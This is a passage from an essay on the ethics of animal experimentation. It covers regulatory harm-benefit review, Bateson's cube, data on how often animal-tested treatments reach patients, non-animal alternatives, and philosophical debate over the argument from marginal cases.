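Taken literally, though, the demand for reasonable certainty is too strict. Cobbe thought a utilitarian should not let merely possible future relief outweigh definite pain now. But a town pays for a fire engine every year even though it may never have a serious fire. A one in twenty chance of helping 40,000 people is worth about as much as the certainty of helping 2,000. A fairer version of her condition would require an honest estimate of the chance and a benefit large enough to justify the harm at those odds.

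### How officials make the check

Regulators ask for roughly this. In the European Union, Directive 2010/63 forbids scientists to start a project until an official authority has evaluated it. The evaluators must:

- judge the project's aims and the benefits that the scientists predict;
- check that the scientists have applied the "3Rs", which means replacing animals where possible, reducing the number used, and refining the methods to cause less suffering;
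- grade the severity of each procedure;
- carry out a harm-benefit analysis, which asks whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' suffering, taking ethical considerations into account;
- decide whether to assess the project again once it is over, which is compulsory if it uses monkeys or other primates, or involves severe procedures.

The Directive also forbids severe pain that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, although a government may provisionally allow an exception. Apart from that limit, it doesn't specify how much animal pain a patient's recovery can justify, so one authority can approve an experiment that another would refuse. In *Ethical use of animals in medicine testing*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes the Directive's final aim as replacing all animal research.

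Britain kept the same test after it left the EU. A committee at the laboratory reviews each proposal, and the Home Office then decides whether to license it. The law allows the use of animals only where there is no alternative, but the officials and committees who apply it may not know what the alternatives are. The UK Government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) describes the Rawle Report's 2023 finding that people at several stages of the approval process lacked specific knowledge of non-animal methods and of when it made scientific sense to use them. A committee can therefore sincerely conclude that there is no alternative because none of its members has heard of one. That is an honest mistake unless the people in charge know about the gap and leave it open. The government promised to carry out the Rawle Report's recommendations in full by the end of 2026.

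American rules require less. The Animal Welfare Act requires a committee at each laboratory, including a vet and someone from outside the institution. A scientist who plans a painful procedure must show the committee that she has considered alternatives and is not needlessly repeating earlier work. The Act does not require anyone to weigh the animals' suffering against the expected benefit, and its regulations bar the committee from setting standards for research design. Scientists with federal health funding must also follow separate rules, which cover the laboratory rats and mice that the Act leaves out. Under those rules, they should consider how relevant their work is to health, knowledge or the good of society. But a company that pays for its own mouse experiments can do them without any federal review.

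All these systems share a weakness. The applicant forecasts the benefit of her own project and wants the licence, so she can overestimate the benefit without lying. Unless her project uses primates or severe procedures, the authority may never compare her forecast with the results.

### Bateson's cube and a stroke experiment

In New Scientist in 1986, the Cambridge zoologist Patrick Bateson proposed a simple aid for deciding which animal experiments should go ahead. He drew a cube whose edges represent the animals' suffering, the quality of the research and the certainty of medical benefit. Projects are placed in the cube by how they rate on all three, and those that fall in its solid part should be rejected. Under his scheme, severe suffering is acceptable only if the research is excellent and the benefit is probable. Excellent basic research with no obvious medical use can go ahead if the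 animals suffer very little.

Suppose a team applies to test a new stroke drug by blocking an artery in each rat's brain and seeing whether the drug limits the damage. The committee sends the application back, and the team revises it.

| | First application | Revised application |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 200, all young and healthy | 120, older and with high blood pressure |
| Doses | Four, two of which another laboratory has already tested | Two |
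| Time of treatment | Ten minutes after the stroke | Three hours after, when a real patient might reach hospital |
| Who judges recovery | The scientist who gave the drug | A colleague who doesn't know which rats got it |
| Care | Anaesthetic during surgery | Anaesthetic, then days of pain relief and soft food, and a painless death for any rat that stops eating |
| Suffering | High | Moderate |
| Quality | Low | High |
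| Certainty of benefit | Low | Somewhat higher, but still low |

The first version is plainly in the solid part of the cube. The second is somewhere in the middle, and reasonable people could disagree about it. The committee has reduced the suffering and improved the science, but it can do little to raise the odds that a stroke drug will work in people.

A utilitarian will find the cube too rigid. It ignores the number of animals, so a project with 20 rats and one with 20,000 can land in the same place. A small chance of curing a very common disease also scores badly, even if the cure would help millions. Bateson's scheme is closer to Cobbe's demand for reasonable certainty than to a utilitarian's sum. It is also easier to use, because a committee can grade a project as "high" or "low" without making up figures for welfare-years.

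### How often the treatments reach patients

In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) made one of the broadest attempts to measure how often treatments tested in animals reach human studies and approval. They collected 122 systematic reviews, which gather all the published evidence on a question by a fixed method. The reviews covered 367 treatments for 54 diseases. The researchers then checked whether each treatment had reached a human study, a randomised controlled trial (which assigns patients to treatment or comparison by chance) and official approval. The table includes only treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, so that most had time to reach approval.

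| Type of disease | Treatments | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Heart and circulation, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |

The 5% is the approval rate for all treatments tested in animals, including any that did the animals no good. It is often misquoted, as in *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 article on how scientists responded to the figure, which describes it as the approval rate for treatments that succeed in animals. More than half of the treatments were for diseases of the heart and circulation, and without them the rate rises to about one in ten. But Ineichen and colleagues suspect that scientists write such reviews more often in fields where something has already worked,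 which would make the 5% too high.

Defenders sometimes cite a more favorable number from the same study, an 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. For each of 62 treatments, the researchers compared the proportion of animal studies that were positive with the proportion of human studies that were positive, and 0.86 is the pooled ratio. It doesn't mean that 86% of the treatments that worked in animals also worked in patients. If half the animal studies and half the human studies of a drug were positive, the ratio would be 1, although nobody would know whether the drug worked. Treatments for the heart and circulation scored 0.88, but only 1% of them were approved. Early human studies are often small and badly controlled, so they, like the animal studies, can make a treatment look better than it is.

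The reviews covered about twelve animal studies for each treatment. If each study used 120 rats, testing one stroke drug would take 1,440 rats, and at a 1% success rate, each approved drug would take roughly 144,000. If an approved drug saved 50,000 people from lasting disability, that would be about three rats per person, which many people who take rats' pain seriously would still accept. A low success rate doesn't make the research wrong if the rare success is big enough, but the benefit to those 50,000 patients has to be weighed against all 144,000 rats, not just the 120 in one experiment.

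A success rate also doesn't show whether the animals were necessary. For about three in ten of the treatments that reached people, the first published animal experiment came after the first human trial. Scientists may have had good reasons to go back to animals, such as finding out how a treatment worked, but these experiments can't have made the first trial safe.

A newer review on a narrower subject, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026), found similar results. It examined 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries in small rodents and found evidence that 20% had led to human trials. The reviewers could trace what happened to 83 of the drugs that reached those trials. Three were new drugs that won approval for the injury the rodents had, and another four did so with caveats. Regulators had approved 29 only for some other condition, and the remaining 47 had failed,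 never won approval or won it only in some regions. The 29 include statins, which doctors prescribe for high cholesterol, so counting the 29 as successes of the injury experiments would be generous.

Earlier audits differ widely because they sampled different kinds of research. *Animal to human translation*, a review of them, describes one that followed 51 requests for ethical approval and found very little effect on patients' treatment within ten years. Another found that about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials. A third audit examined 101 articles announcing promising new treatments based on animal data. Sixteen of the treatments went into clinical trials, and twelve of those trials had positive results. Famous studies do better than ordinary ones, so anyone quoting a success rate should say which studies it covers.

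### Past experiments in Bateson's cube

Pandora Pound and Christine Nicol applied Bateson's cube to real experiments in a 2018 paper in PLoS ONE. They used animal studies of six treatments, including steroids for babies at risk of premature birth, clot-dissolving drugs for stroke, and bisphosphonates, which strengthen bones. Other researchers had already found that the animal and human results agreed for only three of the six. Pound and Nicol asked an expert panel to grade the harm to the animals, and then weighed it against the quality of the studies and the actual benefit to patients.

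The panel most often graded the harm to animals as "severe". Few of the papers mentioned pain relief, and a third reported that some animals died before the experiment was due to end. Pound and Nicol judged all the studies to be of poor quality. Fewer than 7% of them would have been permissible, all of them bisphosphonate studies that caused moderate harm.

Some of this is unfair to the scientists. They may have given painkillers without mentioning it in print, and a committee has to decide before it knows how a treatment will turn out. Six treatments are also a small sample. Steroids before a premature birth and clot-dissolving drugs are now standard treatments that save lives, yet the animal studies of both failed the cube's test, because under the cube a good outcome does not excuse severe suffering in poorly designed research. Before agreeing with that verdict, a utilitarian would want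 to know whether doctors would have had the steroids without the animal studies.

The criticism of quality is harder to answer, because the scientists could have done better studies. Ineichen and colleagues describe the same faults. Researchers have tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals got the drug after about nine and a half minutes, while human patients waited about nineteen. Many researchers did not assign animals to groups at random, or knew which animals had received the drug when they judged the results. A review of 37 stroke treatments found that the benefits shrank from the animal studies to the early human trials, and again in the large trials. If a study is too careless to teach anyone anything, even strong partiality to humans doesn't excuse the suffering it causes.

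### What failures and basic research contribute

One good reply from defenders to the low success rates is that stopping a bad drug is useful. If a compound destroys a rat's liver, volunteers never have to take it, yet in Ineichen's table it counts as a treatment that failed to reach patients.

Animal tests can be useful even if most of the drugs that pass them later fail. The US drug regulator, the FDA, says that more than 90% of drugs that clear animal studies never win its approval, often because human trials show them to be unsafe or ineffective. Critics take this as proof that the animal tests don't work. But suppose that chemists produce 1,000 possible drugs, of which 50 would be safe and effective. Animal tests reject 500 of them, including five of the good ones. Of the 500 that go on to human trials, 45 succeed and 91% fail, even though the tests have protected volunteers from 495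 bad drugs.

Useless tests could produce the same failure rate. If 90 of the 1,000 drugs were good and the animal tests rejected half of all the drugs at random, 45 of the remaining 500 would succeed, which is again a 91% failure rate. We can't tell from the FDA's figure which case is true. We would need to know how the rejected drugs would have performed in people, but nobody gives people the rejected drugs. Animal tests can also miss dangers. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked well in animals and patients, but the animal studies did not reveal a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry.

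Defenders also point out that basic research produces benefits late and in unexpected places. The UK Government gives the example of Herceptin, a breast cancer drug. Scientists discovered its target protein in rat tumours, then produced antibodies against it in mice and hamsters. Research in rats and mice also showed that the molecule TNF drives the inflammation in rheumatoid arthritis, which led to drugs now used for several diseases. An audit that stopped tracking studies after ten years could miss such cases. In Ineichen's sample, the typical delay before approval was ten years, and the longest was 34.

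This reply is correct about timing, but it can be used to excuse almost any experiment, since any of them might prove useful one day. It also makes individual projects harder to defend. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel, who opposed restrictions on animal research, argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which experiments will be illuminating and which will be wasted. If he is right, no single basic experiment can meet Cobbe's demand for reasonable certainty, so defenders have to justify the whole body of research, including the experiments that led nowhere.

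Gallistel overstated the difficulty. We can't predict which well-designed experiment will lead to the next Herceptin, but we can predict that a badly designed one probably won't. Bateson chaired a review, published in 2011, of primate research supported by Britain's main funders. His panel found no clear scientific, medical or social benefit from about 9% of it. Most of the rest had added to scientific knowledge, but the panel saw little direct evidence of new treatments or changes in medical practice. These findings will reassure people who value knowledge for its own sake, but they shouldn't reassure anyone who accepted the animals' suffering for the sake of patients.

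### Whether there is another way

Replacing animals with other methods is now official policy on both sides of the Atlantic, though no authority has promised to do it soon. In November 2025 the UK Government set out plans to end the use of animals in science in "all but exceptional circumstances", including £30 million for a research hub and a new centre to check that alternatives are reliable. It also said that properly regulated animal use was currently essential to human and animal health. A year later the NC3Rs, Britain's national centre for the 3Rs, announced that it would run the new centre. Its chief executive, Vicky Robinson, said there was "still a long way to go".

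The European Union published its own roadmap in 2026, but it deals with safety tests on chemicals, according to Humane World for Animals' *EU roadmap on safety testing reinforces shift towards animal-free science*, so it doesn't cover most medical research. One passage justifies the change on the grounds that non-animal methods could be cheaper and faster and would make European companies more competitive, and that the public wants products that cause no suffering. The mice benefit whatever the reason, but if their protection depends on animal tests costing more, they lose it wherever those tests are cheaper. The drug industry's European federation supports the roadmap, as RAPS's *EU publishes roadmap to reduce reliance on animal testing* reports. For medicines, the EU's new pharmaceutical rules forbid companies to test on animals where a satisfactory alternative exists, according to the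 law firm Abreu Advogados' *EU pharma package*.

A US law of December 2022 recognised non-animal methods as a possible source of the evidence that drug companies need before they try a drug in people. The regulations kept the phrase "animal tests" for almost four years. In July 2026 a bill, the US House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), would have ordered the FDA to change the wording. On 21 September the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaced such phrases with "nonclinical tests". The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence, so a company that wants to avoid animals still has to show that its other evidence is good enough. The FDA also opened a database with 25 examples of companies' non-animal evidence.

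The FDA's practical changes may help animals more. According to the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), the agency has dropped unnecessary six-month primate studies for monoclonal antibodies, which are drugs made from a single type of antibody. It has also relied more on existing evidence in place of cancer studies that use more than 1,000 animals per product.

On 1 October 2026 the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA, 2026) called on regulators and companies to adopt alternatives to animal testing wherever possible and as soon as possible. Its members agreed that there is generally no scientific reason to test generic drugs on animals, or biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. They described completely eliminating animals from several kinds of study, including tests for poisoning and cancer, as "a long-term goal"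 to be reached step by step, and gave no date in that passage. In *Regulators Agree Animal Testing Should End. Eventually*, the vegan newsletter Herbivore Club (2026) complains that a goal without a deadline may never be met. It also cites a European Medicines Agency figure that the number of animals used each year in regulatory tests of medicines roughly halved between 2015 and 2023.

Some tests already work as well without animals, or better. Researchers at Oxford and the drug company Janssen tested 62 drugs and reference compounds on 1,213 simulated human heart cells to see which would cause dangerous heart rhythms. The computer model was 89% accurate, compared with at most 75% for earlier animal studies. Because animal results are sometimes wrong, a replacement should only have to help regulators make the right decision about people, not reproduce the animal result.

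| Task | What scientists can do without animals | What they can't yet do |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | Predict the risk with simulated human cells | Show every effect of the drug on the rest of the body |
| Skin damage and allergy | Use reconstructed human skin, and a statistical model based on data from over 400 chemicals | |
| Screening cancer drugs | Grow small human tumours in the laboratory, which spared almost 300 mice in one liver cancer project | Reproduce a whole animal with its organs working together |
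| Sudden poisoning | Estimate the danger of swallowing a chemical with computer models | Satisfy regulators with those models alone |
| Long-term harm | Study separate steps in how a drug causes damage, and reason from existing data | Reliably reproduce up to two years of exposure, or the effects on a developing foetus or the nervous system |

Computers can also reduce the number of animals in a study that still needs them. Researchers compare treated animals with controls that get no drug, and these controls are typically a quarter of the animals in regulatory safety studies, according to RAPS's *EMA proposes new method to reduce animal drug testing*. In March 2026 the EMA (2026) opened a consultation on "virtual control groups", which use records of suitable animals from earlier studies in place of new animals. This would not spare the treated animals.

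Whether animals are needed therefore depends on the test and the year. For a generic drug, regulators agree that they are usually unnecessary. For a new drug that might harm a foetus, there is no full replacement yet. Understanding Animal Research's *Government publishes alternatives strategy*, from a British group that explains and defends the research, quotes the view that scientists won't be able to phase out animals in the speaker's lifetime. That may be true of animal research as a whole, but it doesn't justify using animals in a test that already has a good replacement. A scientist who was justified in using rabbits in 1990 may be selfish to use them now if she keeps the old method because learning a new one is a nuisance.

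### Spending the same money on people directly

Whether an experiment meets Cobbe's demand that there be no other way depends on its aim. If the aim is to cure heart disease, the only alternatives are other ways to cure heart disease. But defenders often say the aim is to relieve human suffering, and providing clean water would also do that.

The philosopher Fink (1991) developed this into an objection in *Animal Experimentation and the Argument from Limited Resources*, following a suggestion by Ryder. Funders of animal research could instead support other humanitarian work, some of which helps people at least as much and harms no animals. So even if researchers could cure a serious disease only by using animals, we would be justified in leaving it uncured for now and spending the money on food, clean water and basic medical care, and Fink thought we were obliged to. His argument applies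 even if animal research works and needs animals, and it doesn't assume that animals matter morally.

He wrote that 14,000 Americans would die of cancer that day, about ten times the true figure. His number would come to about five million a year, more than twice the number of Americans who died of all causes. The correction helps his case, because it widens the gap between American cancer deaths and the 40,000 children he counted as dying each day. Child deaths have fallen by more than half since he wrote, but millions of young children still die every year, many from causes that are cheap to prevent.

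Fink considered the objection that insulin has saved perhaps 130 million lives, so Banting and Best could hardly have done more good by nursing the poor. He agreed, but replied that many other scientists had worked on diabetes before them, and that nobody knows in advance which project will be the next insulin, whereas we know fairly well what food and clean water will do. He also argued that it is consistent to give poor people medicines that came from animal research while ending the research, because using what we already know harms no additional animals.

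That last reply works less well for medicines that don't exist yet. Vaccines are on Fink's own list of cheap remedies, and scientists used animals to develop the first malaria vaccine, which the World Health Organization recommended for children in 2021. If everyone had followed the advice in his 1991 article, African children would have been among those who lost out. His argument is stronger against research into the diseases of rich countries, or into slightly better versions of drugs that already work.

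The argument also counts against expensive research in general, rather than animal experiments in particular. A laboratory that spends millions on human cells in dishes takes just as much from famine relief, and so does a space programme, as Fink accepted. And if a government cancelled its grants for mouse research, it might spend the savings on roads or tax cuts instead of famine relief. A private donor doesn't have this excuse, because she can give the same money to a different charity.

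Suppose a donor gives to heart research because heart disease runs in her family, although she knows her money would save more lives abroad. She may be entitled to put her family first. But then she can't answer the charge that she is being selfish towards the mice used in the research by saying she did it for humanity.

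## Testing the verdict by putting humans in the animals' place

Suppose a project satisfies the regulators completely. They have counted all the animals' pain, the gain is likely, and nobody knows another way to get it. A utilitarian will then approve of giving 100 monkeys the symptoms of Parkinson's disease to help 40,000 patients. But her calculation includes only how much each subject loses and each patient gains. If 100 humans had the mental capacities of monkeys and would lose just as much, the totals would be the same, so she should approve of using them too. If she refuses, she isn't deciding by the total but by some other standard, which favours her own species.

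The experiment would probably work better on humans, because results from human brains apply more directly to patients. When we assumed that one programme in twenty succeeds, the benefit of the Parkinson's research was 6.7 times the harm. If using human subjects raised the success rate to one in five, the benefit would be about 27 times the harm. Someone who cares only about total benefit and harm should therefore prefer human subjects to monkeys.

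Singer made this into a substitution test for experimenters. BioEdge's *Peter Singer Explains Support for Vivisection* (2025) quotes a letter he wrote to clarify his views after the dispute over Aziz's monkeys. He would judge an animal experiment by whether the experimenter was prepared to do it on humans at a similar mental level, such as people born with irreversible brain damage. Singer isn't proposing experiments on disabled people. He expects nearly every experimenter to refuse, and he wants them to ask themselves why they are willing to use the animal.

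A fair test changes only the species. A scientist who would kill a mouse but not a brain-damaged child may say that the child would lose fifty years of life and the mouse only two. That is a real difference in harm, so she needs to imagine a child who would lose as little as the mouse. Singer asked whether the experimenter would actually kill the child, which is harder to say yes to than whether the killing would be acceptable in principle.

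### Carroll's prediction and Caird's argument

Carroll ended his attack on the thirteenth fallacy, the belief that vivisection would never be extended to humans, by imagining a man on the dissecting table pleading with an anatomist. The man appeals to the inalienable rights of man. The anatomist replies that this is merely a question of relative expediency, and that with such a feeble body the man should be thankful natural selection has spared him so long. The man has no good answer, because he accepted the same reasoning when anatomists applied it to dogs.

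Carroll's prediction has come only partly true. The doctors of the Tuskegee study chose the kind of victims he had feared for, poor men with nobody to defend them. But racism explains their choice better than any habit of vivisecting dogs. Medicine also protects human subjects far better now than it did in 1875.

Mona Caird, a writer and former president of an anti-vivisection league, argued in *The Ethics of Vivisection* (1900) that the only defence anyone gives is that animals are inferior to us. If that is a good reason, she wrote, it must also apply to the people she called idiots, maniacs and criminals, some of whom were in no sense superior to the dogs and horses in laboratories. The average person could then use anyone below average, and exceptional people could use the average. This is a point about logic and doesn't depend on what scientists will do next. She also retold a story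 about a painter in sixteenth-century Florence who obtained a prisoner from the duke and had him crucified to study his face for a religious picture. If an important aim and an inferior victim are enough, she said, the painter was right.

Caird's slide from the lowest to the average isn't inevitable. We could set a minimum and protect everybody above it equally, as a driving licence gives the same rights to people who barely passed the test and people who passed easily. Most criminals have ordinary minds, so they would be well above any such minimum. But some humans would fall below it, and Caird's question about them still needs an answer.

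### The argument in four steps

Philosophers usually call the modern version the argument from marginal cases. Many people dislike the name, since it suggests that disabled people are only marginally human. The argument concerns humans with severe cognitive impairment, and it has four steps:

1. It is wrong to do a harmful non-therapeutic experiment on a human with severe cognitive impairment, even if many patients would benefit.
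2. Some laboratory animals have mental capacities at least equal to those of some of these humans, and can suffer as much.
3. If an experiment is wrong on one of them and right on the other, there must be a morally relevant difference between them.
4. There is no such difference.

So the experiment is wrong on those animals too. Someone who rejects the first step but accepts the other three must conclude that the experiment is right on both or wrong on both.

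The second step applies only to the very few people whose impairments are so profound that a monkey understands more of its surroundings than they do. Most people with intellectual disabilities can talk, make friends and complain about how others treat them, and no monkey can match that. The comparison is less secure for mice and fish, which make up most laboratory animals, because fewer humans have so little awareness, though some do. Babies with anencephaly, for instance, are born without most of the brain and probably feel nothing, so a utilitarian would find it hard to explain why a mouse should suffer in their place.

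The third step is hard to deny, because without it we could treat two similar individuals differently for no reason. If we accept it, our remaining options are to stop experimenting on the animals, allow experiments on the humans, or reject the fourth step by finding a relevant difference between them.

### Frey and the humans he could not rule out

R. G. Frey, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, believed that medical benefit could justify some painful animal experiments. His 1983 paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics, *Vivisection, morals and medicine*, argues that anyone who shares this belief has three choices. They can explain why painful experiments may be done on animals but never on humans, however low a human's quality of life. They can accept that a large enough benefit would justify some painful experiments on humans whose quality of life is low enough. Or they can become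 antivivisectionists. Frey could find no explanation that worked and did not want to give up the medical benefits, so he could not rule out using some humans.

Frey (1997) argued in *Moral community and animal research in medicine* that a life's value depends on its quality, which in turn depends on its richness. A dog enjoys food, warmth and company. An ordinary woman enjoys those too, and she may also fall in love, learn the cello and plan for retirement. Killing her therefore destroys more than killing the dog does, a difference Frey could explain without appealing to species. But a few human lives are much less rich than a healthy dog's, so he concluded that consistency requires researchers to choose humans with a low quality of life as subjects ahead of animals with a higher one.

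Frey thought that animals' lives have value and that their pain counts. In his view, any creature whose experiences can go well or badly, including a rat, belongs to the moral community. He saw why his conclusion shocked people. Christians had held that God values all human lives equally, and he knew of nothing outside religion that would guarantee the same equality. He thought that appeals to moral rights lead to deadlock unless somebody can say why all humans have them and no animals do. In *Animals*, a later essay, Frey (2003) still thought that the dispute over experiments comes down to the comparative value of human and animal life.

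The journal printed two replies, and Frey answered both. Sprigge (1983), in *Vivisection, morals, medicine*, replied as an antivivisectionist philosopher. An antivivisectionist can easily accept Frey's dilemma because he already thinks that the benefits don't justify the pain. The dilemma was harder to accept for William Paton, who wrote the other reply, because he was an Oxford pharmacologist who had long experimented on animals.

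In a Paget lecture defending animal research, Paton had said that the biblical idea that a man is worth more than many sparrows had "become simple fact". AnimalResearch.info's *A limited dominion*, the text of the following year's lecture, quotes this remark. It may be true of people in general, but Frey was asking about particular humans. What is true of a group on average may not be true of every member, just as men are taller than women on average but some men are short.

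The Anglican moralist who quoted Paton in his lecture offered a different reason. He said humans belong to a moral community because they can make moral judgements and find themselves guilty when they fail. That explains why only humans have duties, but, like the argument from voting and paying taxes, it leaves out babies and people with profound brain damage. If they belong to the community anyway, it is because the rest of us have included them, and we could include monkeys too.

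Frey's answer has problems too. A man with six weeks to live has less life to lose than his healthy neighbour, but doctors may not take his kidneys without his consent. So the value of somebody's life may determine how much he would lose by dying, but not whether we may use him. Frey's measure also applies to far more than people with cognitive impairments. A brilliant woman in constant agony may have a worse life than a contented dog, and Frey's rule seems to favour experimenting on her rather than the dog. She could refuse, but if her refusal is decisive however many patients would benefit, she has something very like the moral right that Frey wanted to do without.

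Someone would also have to grade the lives, and healthy people often think disabled people's lives are worse than disabled people themselves say they are. A committee looking for cheap and informative subjects would have a strong motive to make the same mistake.

### Steinbock and the capacities that most humans have

The best-known attempt to find a difference is by the American philosopher Bonnie Steinbock. In *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (1978), she agreed with Singer that phrases like "intrinsic dignity" are no substitute for an argument. She pointed instead to three things that people can do and animals apparently can't.

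- People are responsible for their actions.
- People can help others simply because they recognise that others' needs are a reason to act. An animal may feel sympathy, but if rats get into a house and bite the children, we can't persuade the rats that they are being unjust.
- People want to direct their own lives and not be somebody else's tool. Slavery is an insult to a person even if the master is kind, but a well-kept horse doesn't feel insulted.

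Steinbock thought these capacities make human lives more valuable than animal lives. She also thought human suffering matters more than comparable animal suffering, because pain and disease stop people from using those capacities. She would therefore allow painful animal experiments if they were the only way to free people from crippling diseases.

In reply to Singer's point about clever and dull people, Steinbock argued that we can refuse to rank people by intelligence and still require a minimum level of it. She took this idea from another American philosopher, Kevin Donaghy. In *Singer on Speciesism*, Donaghy defended speciesism by name, arguing that killing a man is more serious than killing a chicken and that something is wrong when people make expensive pet food while children starve.

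The minimum works well against Caird's slide, but it doesn't cover humans who fall below it. Donaghy was willing to say that killing a severely impaired person is less serious than killing a person of normal intelligence. Steinbock saw that this avoids the difficult comparison between the impaired person and a pig. If intelligence determines status, a pig that is cleverer than a particular human should rank above him, and she doubted that Donaghy would accept that.

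She doubted that anyone could find a concrete difference to justify using a chimpanzee rather than a human who reasons less well, but she gave two reasons for taking special care of impaired humans. She said disabled people can't survive without our help, while animals mostly manage very well on their own. She also said that when we consider severely impaired people, we think "That could be me", whereas nobody could have been born a monkey. She admitted that her horror at experiments on impaired humans "may not be a moral emotion", but said it can't be wrong to give our own species extra care.

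Her point about dependence holds for wild animals but not for laboratory animals. A mouse from a long line of cage-bred mice relies on its keepers for every meal and would soon die outside. If it is especially bad to harm those who depend on us, it is especially bad to harm laboratory mice.

Any of us could develop dementia or suffer a brain injury, so "that could be me" is a strong reason to protect people who have. But it is a self-interested reason, which makes it a strange answer to a charge of selfishness. None of us could become a person impaired since birth, so in their case the thought shows only that we identify with them more easily than with animals.

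Steinbock also distinguished between giving our own group extra care and giving outsiders less than we owe them, and she thought only the second resembles racism. That seems right. A father may spend more on his daughter's birthday than on a stranger's, but he may not take the stranger's money to pay for her party. However, the distinction also means that we can't infer how little we owe a monkey from the special care we give disabled people.

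### Potential, grief and lost possibilities

Defenders have proposed several other differences, and each covers a different set of humans.

| Proposed reason for protection | Newborn baby | Human with a profound impairment from birth | Person with advanced dementia | Laboratory monkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is able to take moral responsibility | Not yet | No | No longer | No |
| Will be able to | Yes | No | No | No |
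| Could have been able to | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Depends on human care | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has people who would grieve or protest | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Can suffer | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |

Potential is a good reason to protect babies, because what we do to a baby may harm the adult she becomes. Potential gives no reason to protect a person who will never gain the capacities in question. It is also uncertain how much potential matters by itself, since a first-year medical student is a potential doctor but can't yet prescribe morphine.

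Utilitarians usually prefer to point to side effects. If hospitals used impaired humans in harmful experiments, the subjects' families would be miserable, and other people would be afraid to go to hospital in case they became subjects too. Few families would grieve for a monkey, so the human experiment would do more harm.

We can test how much this explains by using the same made-up units as in the Parkinson's calculation. Suppose each of the 100 human subjects has five relatives who lose two welfare-years each. That adds 1,000 to the harm, which is small compared with a gain of 40,000. If 60 million people also lose an hour of contented life to fear, that adds about 6,850, and the experiment is still justified. If they lose a day each, the fear adds about 164,000, and the experiment is clearly wrong. On this view, whether we may experiment on disabled people depends on how much the news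 frightens the public.

Most people will feel that this answer is about the wrong victims, because the main reason not to give someone a brain disease is what it does to him, regardless of who reads about it. The side effects also disappear if the subject is an orphan and the laboratory keeps the experiment secret, and Frey thought that the outrage might fade if scientists explained themselves well. Side effects can protect animals too, since a utilitarian would have to count people's distress if enough of them were as upset about harm to dogs as Cobbe was.

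Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, has suggested that it matters what a being could have been. A man who suffered brain damage at birth may never become a person in the philosophical sense of a rational and self-aware being. But he could have become one if the birth had gone well, whereas a mouse never could have. Kagan thinks this possibility may give the man a higher moral status than an animal with the same mental life.

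Apart from grief and protest, this is the only row of the table that separates nearly all the humans from the monkey. It also fits the common feeling that the man has suffered a terrible misfortune and a healthy mouse hasn't. Adding an experiment to that misfortune seems especially cruel.

But it is unclear why a lost possibility should make present pain matter more. Someone who could have been a concert pianist doesn't suffer more from a broken finger than anybody else does. The idea might also treat two very similar people differently. Suppose one lost her capacities through lack of oxygen at birth and the other has had a genetic condition since conception. We can easily imagine the first without her impairment, but some philosophers would say that the second would never have existed without those genes. Yet few people think it would be any less wrong to experiment on the second. Scientists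 may also one day be able to give a mouse embryo a much better brain. Ordinary mice could then have been persons, and Kagan would need to explain why a remote possibility counts for less than a near one.

### Nozick's formula and its authors

Many people don't accept adding up harms and benefits as a utilitarian would when the subjects are human. Their view is close to Nozick's formula, utilitarianism for animals and Kantianism for people. Kahane and Caviola (2022) point out in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* that Nozick himself did not endorse it.

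Kagan thinks Nozick's formula is intuitively appealing. Most people refuse to kill one person to save five, but if we could save five rabbits only by killing a sixth, he expects that most of us would regretfully kill it. Beatrice Kidd, the secretary of the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, attacked this way of thinking in *Anti-Vivisection Ethics* (1912). A medical journal, *The Hospital*, had argued that vivisection also reduces suffering among animals. Kidd answered that if vets need to vivisect some animals for the sake of others, then surgeons logically need to vivisect humans. She denied that either was necessary. Someone who accepts Nozick's formula can reply that people have rights and rabbits don't, but then has to explain what gives people those rights.

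If the answer is reason or autonomy, the formula doesn't protect all humans. Jeff McMahan, who holds a similar view, reserves his strongest protection for persons, so humans who are not persons don't get it. Woollard (2021), in *Utilitarianism for animals*, is inclined to count humans of every cognitive ability as "people" but says that she can't defend this in the space of her paper. Most users of the formula don't mention this gap.

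That gap makes Nozick's formula look like a rule that its beneficiaries wrote. Suppose a club decides that nobody may ever borrow a member's coat, but that members may take a stranger's coat if enough of them are cold. The members say they have a special dignity because they can recite the club's constitution. When someone points out that several members can't recite it, they say those members count anyway. The strangers would be right to suspect that the members chose the boundary first and looked for a reason afterwards.

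A rule can benefit the people who made it and still be right, so suspicion alone doesn't prove it wrong. Patients benefit from the rule that doctors need their consent, and this doesn't count against the rule. But the consent rule has a justification that covers everyone it protects, with special arrangements for those who can't consent. Nozick's formula still needs a justification that covers everyone it protects.

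Kagan rejects the formula because he doesn't think such a sharp line between people and animals can be defended. A child gains her capacities gradually and a person with dementia loses them gradually, so it would be odd if complete protection appeared or vanished on a single day. He argues that people who believe in rights should give them to animals too, but weaker ones. The table compares what each view allows when the gain is greater than the harm.

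| View | Harming some humans to save more humans | Harming some animals to save more animals | Harming animals to save humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same rights for every species | No | No | No |
| Nozick's formula | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks of status, with equal protection inside each rank | No | No | Yes |
| Rights that weaken by degrees | Only for an enormous gain | For a smaller gain, but not for any gain at all | Yes |

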